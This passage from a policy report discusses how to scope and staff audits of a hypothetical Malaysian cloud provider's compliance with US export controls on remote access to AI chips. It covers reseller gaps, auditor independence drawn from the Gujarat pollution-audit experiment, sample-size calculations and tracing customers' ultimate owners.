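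An audit can cover a wide list of customers and still apply a strict test of who is restricted. AnJie Broad explains that Chinese founders or staff, or a minority Chinese shareholder, do not by themselves make a company restricted. Hong Kong counts as China, so an auditor working from an old country list could miss customers there.

Resellers are harder to audit. Suppose one rents 600 of the 1,000 chips in Penang. If the audit stops at Selat's contract, the reseller counts as one customer with no problems in its file. A wider audit would include the reseller's own customer records, but the reseller may refuse to share them unless its contract gives Selat audit rights. If it refuses, the auditor can still work out the worst case. The 600 chips total about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but one Chinese company using most of them could take up more than half of the Penang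 site and so fall under the older control. The auditor should report those chips as unverified rather than compliant.

Some customers use the chips themselves but on someone else's behalf. AnJie Broad suggests asking who proposed the training, who decides what the work involves, who receives the finished model, and whether anyone subcontracts or resells the capacity. These are good scoping questions because a customer can answer them without revealing its code.

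How much compute to count is less obvious. If a developer rents 2,000 chips and only one of its fifty clients is a restricted-country company, counting all 2,000 seems harsh, but Selat doesn't have the usage records needed to count only that client's share. A workable rule is to count the full amount unless the developer produces evidence for a smaller one.

### Systems and subcontractors

The narrowest audit would cover only the software in which Selat's staff record customer checks. That would show whether staff filled in the forms, but not whether a customer who failed got machines anyway. To find that out, the auditor has to follow a customer from the sales record through the ownership check and the contract to the scheduler that allocates chips, and then to the bill. The scope should also include any way of granting access by hand, since an engineer who can add a customer directly to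 the scheduler can bypass every earlier step.

Shared clusters make it harder to decide what the audit covers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that several customers may share the same resources and that work may move between connected sites. An inventory of servers won't show who could use them, so the auditor needs the scheduler's quotas and the record of changes to those quotas.

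Cloud contracts usually make the provider responsible for securing the buildings and machines, and the customer responsible for securing its own accounts, software and data. This split works less well for eligibility, because Selat knows how many chips it has handed over, but only the customer may know who will receive the model. Each side could then blame the other when something goes wrong, so the scope statement should specify what Selat has to obtain for each fact that only the customer knows, such as a signed statement with supporting contracts.

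Selat also outsources some of the work. A vendor screens customers' names and ownership, and the Penang landlord controls the doors. Accountants can either test such a supplier's controls too (the "inclusive" method) or name the supplier but leave its controls untested (the "carve-out" method). A carve-out is fine for the landlord's cooling system but a bad idea for the screening vendor. If the vendor's database lists the wrong parent company for a customer, Selat's staff can follow every step and still approve a company they should refuse. The vendor may not welcome a separate auditor from each of its clients, so Selat's auditor may have to settle for running companies whose ownership is already known through the tool and checking the results.

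### What a clean cloud report leaves out

A large provider will probably start by giving the auditor several existing certificates. These are useful, but they were mostly designed to reassure customers that their data is safe with the provider.

| Report | How it draws its boundary | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Management describes the system, and may carve out suppliers | Security, plus any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy that management chooses |
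| ISO 27001 | The company defines the scope and justifies the controls it leaves out | How the company manages information security |
| FedRAMP | A boundary around the cloud service that handles US federal data | Security controls for government use |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls | By role, such as cloud provider, model developer or customer | Security and related risks of AI services |

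A company can get a clean report under SOC 2, a US accountants' standard, without anyone checking whether export law allowed its customers' accounts. One SOC 2 criterion requires the company to register and authorise new users before giving them access. An accountant might sample Selat's new accounts, including the Thai subsidiary's, find an approval for every one, and correctly report no exceptions, because the criterion concerns only whether someone authorised each account.

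The other reports have similar gaps. An ISO 27001 certificate might cover South but not Penang. The standard calls for companies to identify legal duties that bear on information security, so a thorough assessor could come across the export rules, but the assessor's job does not include tracing customers' parent companies. A FedRAMP boundary would normally leave out a commercial hall in Johor.

An auditor can still save time with these reports. If Selat's SOC 2 report covers the scheduler and the billing system, it may already contain tests of who can alter a usage record. The auditor should check that it covers the same sites and months as the audit, and read the exceptions as well as the opinion. Accountants can add criteria to a SOC 2 examination, so a regulator could ask them to include customer eligibility.

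### The period and the level of assurance

A one-day snapshot is easy to take and works well enough for counting servers, but it works badly for measuring access because TPP is a rate. A customer that uses 900 H100s for three days a month averages about 90, yet on those three days it has access to more than 14 million TPP. The rule as summarised has no minimum duration, so auditors should use the highest allocation in the period, not the average.

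A longer period also catches customers whose owners change after they sign up. But detailed logs may no longer exist after a few months, and the auditor may have to apply different rules to different dates. For a first audit of Selat, 19 November 2026 is a natural start because the new rule took effect that day. Running the period to the end of June 2027 would include the February deadline for existing services. That deadline applies to a "significant volume" of compute, which BIS has not defined. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the phrase to include anything above 12 million TPP, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers customers just below that level.

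Auditors also offer different levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state that Selat complied in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest a material failure to comply. A regulator will want the stronger statement, but it costs more and the auditor sometimes can't support it. The auditor can give reasonable assurance on Selat's chip counts and ownership checks, but often can't on what a customer did with the chips without seeing the customer's work. It is better to give the two subjects different levels of assurance than to give one confident opinion on both.

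### Choosing customers by size or by risk

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to decide which customers get a full check. Everyone can calculate in advance which customers exceed it, and Selat cannot complain that the auditor singled out a particular customer. But a customer with 757 H100s is one chip short of the 12 million TPP threshold, and customers who know the threshold can split their orders to stay under it. Thresholds also change. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence, more than twice today's figure.

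Risk-based selection lets the auditor examine small customers that look unusual. Katten's warning signs include large dedicated clusters, opaque resellers, affiliates under Chinese control and capacity spread over linked campuses. But two auditors may choose different customers, and a crude idea of risk could lead auditors to suspect anyone with a Chinese name.

It seems best for the auditor to fully check every corporate group above a threshold set well below the legal one, add customers with specific warning signs, and choose some of the rest at random. Only the random sample tests whether the warning signs are any good.

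### A sample scope statement

For Selat, the result could look like this:

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To determine whether Selat identified its restricted-country customers, measured their compute correctly and held any licence it needed |
| Criteria | Sections 744.23 and 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, as in force on each date, and Selat's written customer-check procedures |
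| Companies | Selat Cloud and Selat Assets. Selat Property is out of scope because it neither owns chips nor sells access; the auditor will confirm this from invoices and contracts |
| Sites | North, South and Penang. The auditor will test whether any of them are linked and will not rely on Selat's classification |
| Hardware | All chips and servers under the US advanced-computing controls, including those in foreign-made servers |
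| Customers | All customers with access at any time in the period, including trials, former customers and group companies |
| Full checks | Every corporate group that reached 6 million TPP, every reseller, customers with documented warning signs, and a random selection of the rest |
| Indirect users | Resellers' customers, and companies for which a customer trains or supplies models. Where evidence is missing, the auditor will report the compute as unverified |
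| Counting method | Highest simultaneous access, by legal entity, by corporate group and for all restricted-country customers together, at each site and across linked sites. Also the largest restricted-country user's share of each site |
| Systems | Sales records, ownership checks, contracts, scheduler, manual access, billing, chip inventory and network links between sites |
| Suppliers | The screening vendor is in scope. The Penang landlord is in scope for entry records only |
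| Period | 19 November 2026 to 30 June 2027 |
| Assurance | Reasonable for customer ownership, chip counts and licences; limited for what customers did with the compute |
| Exclusions | Customers' code, training data and model weights; general cybersecurity, except controls that protect the records above |
| Changes | Selat must report new sites, links, resellers and chip upgrades within five working days. Only the regulator can approve a reduction in scope, and the final report will list every one |

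## Choosing who audits, and keeping them independent

The choice of who audits Selat Cloud affects what the auditors can see, what they know how to check, and whether they have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could send its own officers, or Selat could hire a private firm that BIS has accredited. An export licence could require Selat to accept an outside consultant whom the Commerce Department has approved. A regulator could also put Selat on a list of critical suppliers and supervise it permanently. BIS already inspects companies, and Commerce has approved at least one such consultant. Accrediting private firms is still a proposal, and permanent supervision of cloud companies exists mainly in European finance.

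### Inspection by BIS

BIS officers earn no fee from the companies they visit, and BIS agents can open criminal or administrative cases based on what the officers find. But BIS has very few officers. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations, plus two special agents who flew out from the United States to cover other countries. BIS gave these figures in its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (May 2026).

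The audit concerned end-use checks. In most of these, an officer visits a foreign buyer to see whether the buyer has the goods on site and is using them as the rules allow. The result is favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete the check, unverified. BIS recorded 2,988 checks for the two years, of which 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. The Inspector General's staff reviewed 157 of the 676: all 38 unfavourable results, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 favourable ones picked by judgement.

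In 111 of the 157 files (71%), BIS's case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. BIS staff later produced documents for 79 of them, but for seven they could not find even the trip report. The sample left out nearly all the favourable checks, so the 71% applies to the cases where BIS was most likely to need the evidence later, not to all 676 checks.

Follow-up was also inconsistent. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead, although BIS's guidelines required one. Of the 94 companies or people that officers could not verify, BIS never put 15 on its internal watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. The eight specialists who chose what to inspect each used their own method. One searched the past 12 months of shipments, another went back five years, and none carried out a risk assessment.

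BIS replied that almost 20% of these checks had produced unfavorable findings about the buyer, which it took as a sign that the checks work. Officers evidently find problems when they visit, but BIS had aimed the checks at suspicious shipments, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many violators BIS misses.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), followed in June and covered China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS approved 642 checks on goods that had already arrived there, or roughly one for every 14,600 of the about 9.35 million exports. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit on the fair grounds that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless.

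The other findings are harder to excuse. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the case system after months or years, and 23 of those had never taken place. Half of the remaining 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS's managers learned of this from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot flag overdue checks. BIS accepted both of the Inspector General's recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, pointing out that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

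Congress raised BIS's funding by 23% for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to WITA's *The Hidden Export Compliance Crisis Inside the Tariff Optimization Rush*. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap. More money also doesn't determine how BIS will use its staff. In *Export Controls* (2025), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, called on Commerce to improve its workforce planning.

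For an audit like Selat's, the skills of BIS's officers may be a bigger problem than their number. An officer who can confirm that a machine tool is on the factory floor can probably count servers, but reading a scheduler's quota history or tracing a Thai subsidiary to its Chinese parent takes different skills. BIS's officers may be most useful investigating cases where they suspect fraud and making surprise checks on other people's audits.

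### Private auditors accredited by BIS

In March 2026, Aarne and Grunewald proposed requiring importers of goods such as AI chips to hire BIS-accredited auditors. BIS would also approve the audit plans. The auditors would use random site visits as their basic method and report any evidence of a violation to BIS.

BIS could create this duty by making the audit a condition of individual licences, or by creating a licence exception that lets a shipment go without the licence it would normally need if the buyer uses an approved auditor. Buyers would probably like the exception, because it would spare them an application. But BIS would lose its chance to refuse the shipment in advance, so a weak auditor would do more damage than under a licence.

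Aarne and Grunewald estimate that three BIS staff could set up the programme in two to five months, before a permanent team of 6 to 14 took over. They base this partly on BIS's existing work with validated end users, which involves vetting companies, reading periodic reports and arranging site visits. The November rule has since ended the data centre part of that work.

The proposal estimates a cost of about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price, and treats this as an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. For Selat's 5,000 chips, that is $12,500 a year. The estimate assumes about 70 inspections a month per million chips, or roughly $3,000 a visit. That may pay for someone to count servers in Johor and open a few of them, but not for the audit in Selat's scope statement, which covers customer ownership, resellers, the scheduler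 and seven months of access records. The proposal was mainly about finding diverted chips, so its low estimate shouldn't be used as a budget for auditing customer checks.

Aarne and Grunewald would let several kinds of company apply to be auditors, including the Big Four accountancies, inspection firms such as SGS and TÜV, and new specialists. They also mention manufacturers, which seem a poor choice. A chip maker knows its product better than anyone, but it would be auditing its own customers and could lose its next sale over a bad finding. Many of the other firms already work for cloud providers, so few may be free of conflicts.

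Liability is the least developed part of the scheme. BIS could penalise an auditor for departing from its approved plan, but an auditor that followed a mediocre plan and missed a diversion would seem to face no penalty, so a lot depends on the BIS staff who approve the plans. BIS could also withdraw accreditation from auditors with poor results, but it would need a way to identify those results.

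### Auditors required by an export licence

One such arrangement is already running at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The GPU section of its supercomputer, Shaheen III, runs on US chips under a BIS export licence. The Commerce Department approved the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as the site's "third-party security consultant". Alvarez & Marsal also wrote the main public account of the arrangement, *Verifying the Stack* (2026).

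According to this account, KAUST derived its controls directly from the licence conditions. A university committee had been reviewing research projects since 2009, and KAUST extended its work to screening end uses, controlling AI models and setting rules for data. The machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026, so the controls evidently did not stop it from running well. An auditor would want to know whether they would catch a researcher working for a forbidden company, which the ranking does not show.

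The Alvarez & Marsal consultants declare their interest in a footnote and ask readers to take it into account. They hold the KAUST job, and the paper recommends making such jobs a permanent part of the export regime. They also disclose that, while at another firm, they helped design and implement the secure environment at G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that is their other main example. The disclosure is to their credit, but an outside review of either site would be better evidence than their own praise.

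The G42 example is also at an earlier stage than the KAUST one. *Verifying the Stack* presents G42's "Assurance Compute Framework" as a working model, but G42's undated announcement describes an "intent to develop and implement" it.

| Part of G42's scheme | Status in G42's announcement |
|---|---|
| Regulated Technology Environment: access controls, staff screening, logging and separation of users, developed under US and UAE government guidance | Described as an existing environment in which the advanced US chips "will operate" |
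| Continuous, checkable information on where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised | Planned |
| Cryptographic tracking of how much compute each cluster uses | Planned |
| Extension to other countries in Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership | An aspiration |

The achievements the consultancy credits to G42 are weak evidence for the framework. One is Med42, a medical language model from October 2023, more than two years before Pax Silica began. Another is a highly ranked computer cluster in Buffalo, New York, where a US company can send chips without an export licence.

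Licence conditions solve the problem of access, because an operator that wants the chips agrees to the auditor before the chips arrive. A Saudi university can consent to terms that BIS could not impose on it. The auditor can also start while the engineers can still change the design.

However, starting early can compromise the auditor's independence. Alvarez & Marsal want the outside verifier "embedded from design through operations", but a firm that helps design a control and later tests it is reviewing its own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. A regulator could avoid this by having one firm advise and another audit.

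These projects are also slow and expensive. Alvarez & Marsal expect a typical large programme starting from scratch to take 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified production, and to spend a single-digit percentage of its total cost on assurance. Selat's chips would cost $250 million at the value implied by Aarne and Grunewald's estimate, and even 1% of that is $2.5 million. This is 200 times the $12,500 for inspections, though it pays for building the controls as well as checking them. An ordinary data centre company in Johor also lacks the support from heads of state and the individually negotiated licences that the consultancy acknowledges were among KAUST and G42's unusual advantages.

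### Permanent supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators in Europe faced a similar problem when banks moved their systems to a few cloud companies. The regulators could inspect the banks, but the banks had little power to inspect a cloud company like Amazon. The EU and the UK responded by giving regulators powers over the suppliers themselves.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities designate certain technology suppliers as critical. They consider how many financial firms depend on a supplier, what functions the firms use it for, and how easily they could switch. One of the three authorities becomes each critical supplier's lead overseer and works through a joint examination team, with staff from the European authorities and national regulators.

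The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer can only recommend fixes for the weaknesses it finds, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using a supplier that ignores its recommendations. Suppliers pay for the oversight through fees and don't choose their examiners. Inspections outside the EU, such as at a site in Johor, need the supplier's consent and no objection from the host country.

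In the newer UK version, the Treasury decides which companies to designate as "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly. According to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), the regulators will also periodically review whether each company still meets the criteria and advise the Treasury. The regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers. They can also call for a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert who investigates a particular question for the regulator at the supplier's expense.

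By July 2026 the European authorities had designated 19 suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). They published their first list in November 2025, so the examination teams have had about a year. UK supervision began on 13 July 2026 with companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added five more companies in November, bringing the total to nine. It is too early to tell how strict the UK regulators will be. The first four companies all publicly welcomed their designation, which may mean they don't expect it to harm them.

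Both regimes deal with outages, not forbidden customers, and the UK powers cover only the services that suppliers provide to the financial sector. The UK regime could widen a little. A parliamentary committee has suggested that the government may need to designate specific AI firms too, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). But the committee, too, was worried about what happens if a supplier fails.

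The legal model is still useful for compute. A regulator that supervises the same few companies every year can learn how their systems work, and doesn't need a contract clause to get documents. A compute version would have to designate companies by how many controlled chips they run, because a provider with no bank customers could still matter a great deal. It would also have to name the right companies within each group, because a group can divide its contracts, servers and staff among several subsidiaries, as Selat does. The UK, for instance, designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, not Google as a whole.

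### How the four arrangements compare

| | Access | Skill | Cost | Independence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS inspects | Can demand records; visits abroad need the host government's agreement | Good at physical checks and investigations, unproven on cloud systems | Taxpayers pay | No fee at stake, but the government's priorities affect what it checks | Companies can seldom sue over a careless inspection |
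| Accredited private auditor | As wide as the contract and the BIS-approved plan | Varies by firm; BIS can test it before accrediting | Importer pays; low for counting chips, much higher for customer checks | Weak if the importer can pick and dismiss the auditor | BIS can penalise a departure from the plan, but perhaps not a missed violation |
| Auditor required by licence | As wide as the licence conditions, and can begin before the chips arrive | Can match the site, but few people have the whole mix of skills | High, and easier for very large projects to bear | Better if the government approves the choice; weaker if the auditor also designs the controls | Unsettled among supplier, operator, auditor and host country |
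| Permanent supervisor | Legal powers to obtain information, with limits abroad | Grows over years with the same companies | Suppliers pay fees in the EU | No client to lose, but may grow too close to the few firms it supervises | The supplier stays responsible, and so do the banks that use it |

A regulator can combine these. For Selat, a licence condition could guarantee access, an accredited firm could do the audit, and BIS officers could return unannounced to check part of it. This leaves open who chooses the firm and who pays it, and there is good experimental evidence on why that matters.

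### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks and pays a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

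Their sample was all 473 factories subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
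- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of these factories so they could compare the auditors' reports with something close to the truth.

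Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Factories told the researchers that they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

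The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories under the new system was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. The pollution result is less certain, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

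Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season and reported more honestly when the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

### What carries over to compute

Auditors in Gujarat lied even though the state already had most of the safeguards people usually propose. It certified auditors and made them renew their certificates every two years. It could strike off an auditor for false reports, and it barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

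This raises doubts about the accredited-auditor proposal, which relies on accreditation and penalties but lets the importer hire the auditor. Having BIS approve audit plans would help, but an auditor can follow a plan and still choose what to write down. Supporters could answer that a Big Four firm, unlike a small audit firm in Surat, has a worldwide reputation to protect. That probably helps, but the problem has persisted elsewhere among firms with large reputations. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit rating agencies, some of which suggests that an agency's ratings differ more from those of an investor-paid rival when the agency has more business at stake with the rated company.

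Other parts of the experiment apply less well to compute. A boiler's smoke can be measured, and a second engineer can measure it again ten days later. A customer's ownership can be a matter of judgement, and by June the only evidence of how it used chips in March is logs that the provider controls. The experiment also had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of similar factories, while compute has far fewer audit firms and similar sites. A flat fee that suits a textile mill would be too high for auditing a small data centre and far too low for a large one.

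The Gujarat regulator also acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories, so factories had good reason to fear an honest report. The Inspector General's findings about BIS might give an operator less reason to fear one.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which hints that the bonus had an effect. But the bonus was not randomised, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

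### Assignment, payment, rotation and back-checks

A version for AI compute could start with BIS removing any accredited firm that has a conflict of interest, then drawing Selat's auditor at random from the rest. Selat could object only on narrow grounds, for instance that the auditor also works for a direct competitor. Drawing from the full list would be a mistake if only three firms on it understood schedulers, so BIS might have to use a shorter list for complicated sites.

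Selat would still bear the cost, but through a fund that pays the auditor. The fee should depend on factors known in advance, such as the number of sites, customers and resellers, and never on the audit's result. US law bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications, so a compulsory levy would probably need an act of Congress. A licence condition requiring Selat to deposit the fee with an independent trustee might be a way around this, but its legality would need to be tested.

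Rotating auditors seems to be a weak safeguard on its own. The three-year limit in Gujarat did not stop false reports, presumably because a factory that had to change auditors could look for another lenient one. In 2002, US lawmakers considered requiring companies to rotate their auditors but left the requirement out of the law, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified for it. Rotation also wastes knowledge, since a new auditor may need months to understand how a provider allocates its machines. If BIS appointed each auditor for a fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps three years, some of that knowledge would be kept. Selat could not dismiss the auditor for an unfavorable report or reward a favorable one with another term.

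An audited provider could still reward its auditor with other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limits on the other services an auditor may sell, cooling-off periods before staff move between auditor and client, and public registers of conflicts. It also notes that many AI experts own shares in AI companies. For compute audits, the register should also cover shares in chip makers and cloud providers, and any consulting for them.

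Back-checks need the most adaptation. Suppose Selat's auditor examines 100 customer files and a second auditor repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. The second auditor has about a 68% chance of reviewing at least one wrongly cleared customer if there are five, but only a 20% chance if there is one. Forbidden customers are likely to be few, so it would be better to repeat all the largest and most doubtful files and choose only the rest of the sample at random. BIS could also add invented customers whose true ownership it already knows, with or without Selat's help. The first auditor would have to keep sealed copies of the logs it used so that the second has something to check.

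Tying auditors' pay to their accuracy is worth trying once there are enough back-checks to measure it. The accuracy score should count false alarms as well as customers the auditors missed, or they will learn to flag every company with a Chinese director.

BIS would then have to read the back-check reports and act on them. Its present case system can't alert a supervisor that a check is two years overdue, so chasing late files would have to be the job of at least one of the 6 to 14 staff.

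## Testing a provider's checks on its customers

Whether Selat needs a licence depends on who its customers are, so its auditor will spend much of the time on customer files. The auditor has to find out whether Selat's staff recognise restricted-country companies before handing over any chips. People have proposed ways to audit such checks at chip exporters, but the evidence on how well the checks work comes from banks and from firms that set up companies.

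### Reading the policy and following one customer

The auditor first compares Selat's written procedure with the rules. In its summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers' ownership and control. That phrase leaves a lot open, so the auditor needs a fuller list to check against. Avellar and Grunewald give one for high-risk buyers of chips:

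- legal name, registration number and address
- parent companies, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, with their percentages
- directors, top executives and large shareholders
- intended use, and where the computers are
- certifications, and signed statements ruling out military and weapons uses

Staff then screen the names against US government lists of sanctioned or restricted parties. A procedure that stops there is inadequate, because a company headquartered in Shenzhen can be on none of the lists. The procedure should also specify who may approve a customer, who may overrule a refusal, and how often staff recheck ownership. Avellar and Grunewald warn that such screening works before a sale but not as continuing monitoring. This matters for cloud providers because a customer may change owners during a contract.

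Even a good procedure is weak evidence of good practice. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the strictness of countries' financial-secrecy laws with how often firms there asked customers for identification. They called the relationship relatively strong, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often firms asked. Although they compared countries rather than companies, an auditor should expect a similar gap between Selat's manual and what its staff do.

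To see the gap, the auditor follows one customer from the first enquiry to the first bill. The Thai company that rents 500 H100s at South would be a good choice. Each employee who handled the account shows the auditor what they did, along with the screening vendor's result and any alert. The auditor notes the time of each step and asks what would have happened if its result had been different. One case can show where staff could skip a step, though not how often they do. The auditor should choose the customer, since Selat would probably offer its tidiest file. The auditor should also follow a second customer whose order was urgent.

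### How many files to read

Suppose a large provider has thousands of customers and 5% of the files are bad, meaning that staff cleared someone they should have refused or investigated further. A file picked at random is fine 95% of the time, so the chance that *n* files are all fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file, the auditor needs to bring that down to 5%:

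**0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4**

The auditor therefore reads 59 files. This number is nearly the same for 5,000 customers as for 50,000, but it rises quickly if bad files are rarer. If 1% of the files were bad, the auditor would need to read 299.

If all 59 files in a sample are fine, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all files are bad. A provider with 2,000 customers could still have almost 100 bad files.

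The calculation changes when there are few customers. Take a provider with 40 large customers, of whom two are bad. The auditor misses both only if both are among the files left unread. After *n* files, the chance of that is:

**(40 − n)/40 × (39 − n)/39**

If the auditor reads 30 of the 40 files, the chance of missing both bad customers is (10 × 9) ÷ (40 × 39), or 5.8%. With 31 files, it is (9 × 8) ÷ (40 × 39), or 4.6%. So the auditor must read 31 files to get the same 95% chance of finding at least one bad customer, and 38 if there is only one.

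An auditor who has read 31 of 40 files might as well read the other nine. A reasonable rule is to read every file when the sample would be more than about half the group, or when even one wrong customer would be a serious breach. Large compute customers usually meet both conditions. Selat's scope statement requires a full check of every corporate group that reached 6 million TPP. Its 5,000 H100s can serve at most 13 groups of that size at once, so sampling makes sense only for its smaller customers.

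Both calculations assume that the auditor recognises a bad file on reading it. If the auditor spots only 70% of bad files, the sample of 59 has to grow to 85. In the group of 40, even reading every file would give only a 91% chance of catching at least one of the two bad customers. Past a certain point, the auditor gains more by reading each file more carefully than by enlarging the sample.

Carlson and Huneke's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* gives an example of careless reading from a 2024 US Senate report on chip makers, which quoted a company's audit official describing audits of distributors as "not difficult" and "scripted". Carlson and Huneke, who advise companies on export controls, assume that a small share of bad actors accounts for much of the diversion. If so, giving every distributor the same easy audit would hardly affect diversion.

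### Repeating the checks

For each selected file, the auditor should redo the check before looking at Selat's conclusion, because it is hard to stay sceptical of an answer one has already seen. Comparing the two results may then show that Selat's staff reached the wrong conclusion, or that they reached the right one without enough evidence. The second failure is less serious, but it suggests they would have cleared a bad customer too.

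Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for chip exporters would make this comparison easier by standardising the paperwork. For each high-risk customer, the exporter would file a form with BIS attesting that staff had screened the customer against all the relevant lists, verified its beneficial owners, and either found no red flags or resolved and documented them. For customers above a size threshold, the exporter would also upload a machine-readable report from an accredited auditor or screening platform. The report would cover the customer's ownership, affiliations, sites and intended use, the screening results, and any red flags and how staff dealt with them. It would end with an overall rating of low, medium or high risk.

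BIS officers would read all the high-risk reports. The design also mentions sampling but gives no sample sizes. These matter because a front company that fools the screening platform will get a low rating, so officers should also read some low-risk reports chosen at random. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium, meaning that a sophisticated company could still evade them. They say the rating is their own judgement, not the result of tests.

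An attestation also needs evidence from outside the company. Carlson and Huneke point out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are only a customer's statements about itself, and someone who intends to evade the rules will sign one. They suggest reviewing sales over time to see which new customers "picked up the slack" after export controls ended certain sales. At Selat, if a Chinese customer gave up 600 chips in late November and a new Singaporean company took 580 the following week, the auditor should read the Singaporean company's file first.

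The customer's business should also fit its order. At $5 per chip-hour, 500 H100s cost about $1.8 million a month. If the renting company's latest accounts show $300,000 in annual revenue, someone else is probably paying. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing the declared use with registry filings and annual reports, but concede that a well-funded adversary could buy or build a front company with a plausible business.

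### Tracing owners to the ultimate parent

To trace ownership, the auditor starts with the company named on the contract and identifies its shareholders, then the shareholders of each corporate shareholder, until the chain ends in a person, a government or a company that nobody controls. For every link, the auditor records the percentage of shares, the voting rights, who can appoint directors, the date, and the document that supports each fact.

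The auditor should check who has the majority at each link in a customer's ownership chain, because suppliers have to ask about indirect control as well as ownership. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of Selat's Thai customer. The group controls the customer, because it can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in the Thai company. An auditor who only multiplied the two percentages would get 36% and could mistake the group for a minority owner without control.

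The auditor also has to establish where the ultimate parent is headquartered. A group may have its top company in the Cayman Islands and its management in Shanghai, so a certificate of incorporation isn't enough. Annual reports, the address of the executive offices and the places where directors work are better evidence.

Official registers are useful for finding leads, but they aren't enough on their own. Findley and colleagues noted in a 2022 paper that the new public registers of beneficial owners had no way of verifying entries. The UK register included a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". A plausible false name would be much harder to notice. The auditor should support a register entry with evidence that is harder to invent, such as audited accounts or bank records showing who put up the company's money.

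Payments are often the quickest clue to who owns a customer. If a company that is not on the ownership chart pays the Thai customer's bills, the auditor should find out why. Sometimes the ownership chain leads to a country that keeps shareholder records private, and the customer refuses to provide its own records. The auditor should then report that the owner was not established and state how many chips the customer can use, so that the regulator can judge how much the missing information matters.

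### What failure looks like in the records

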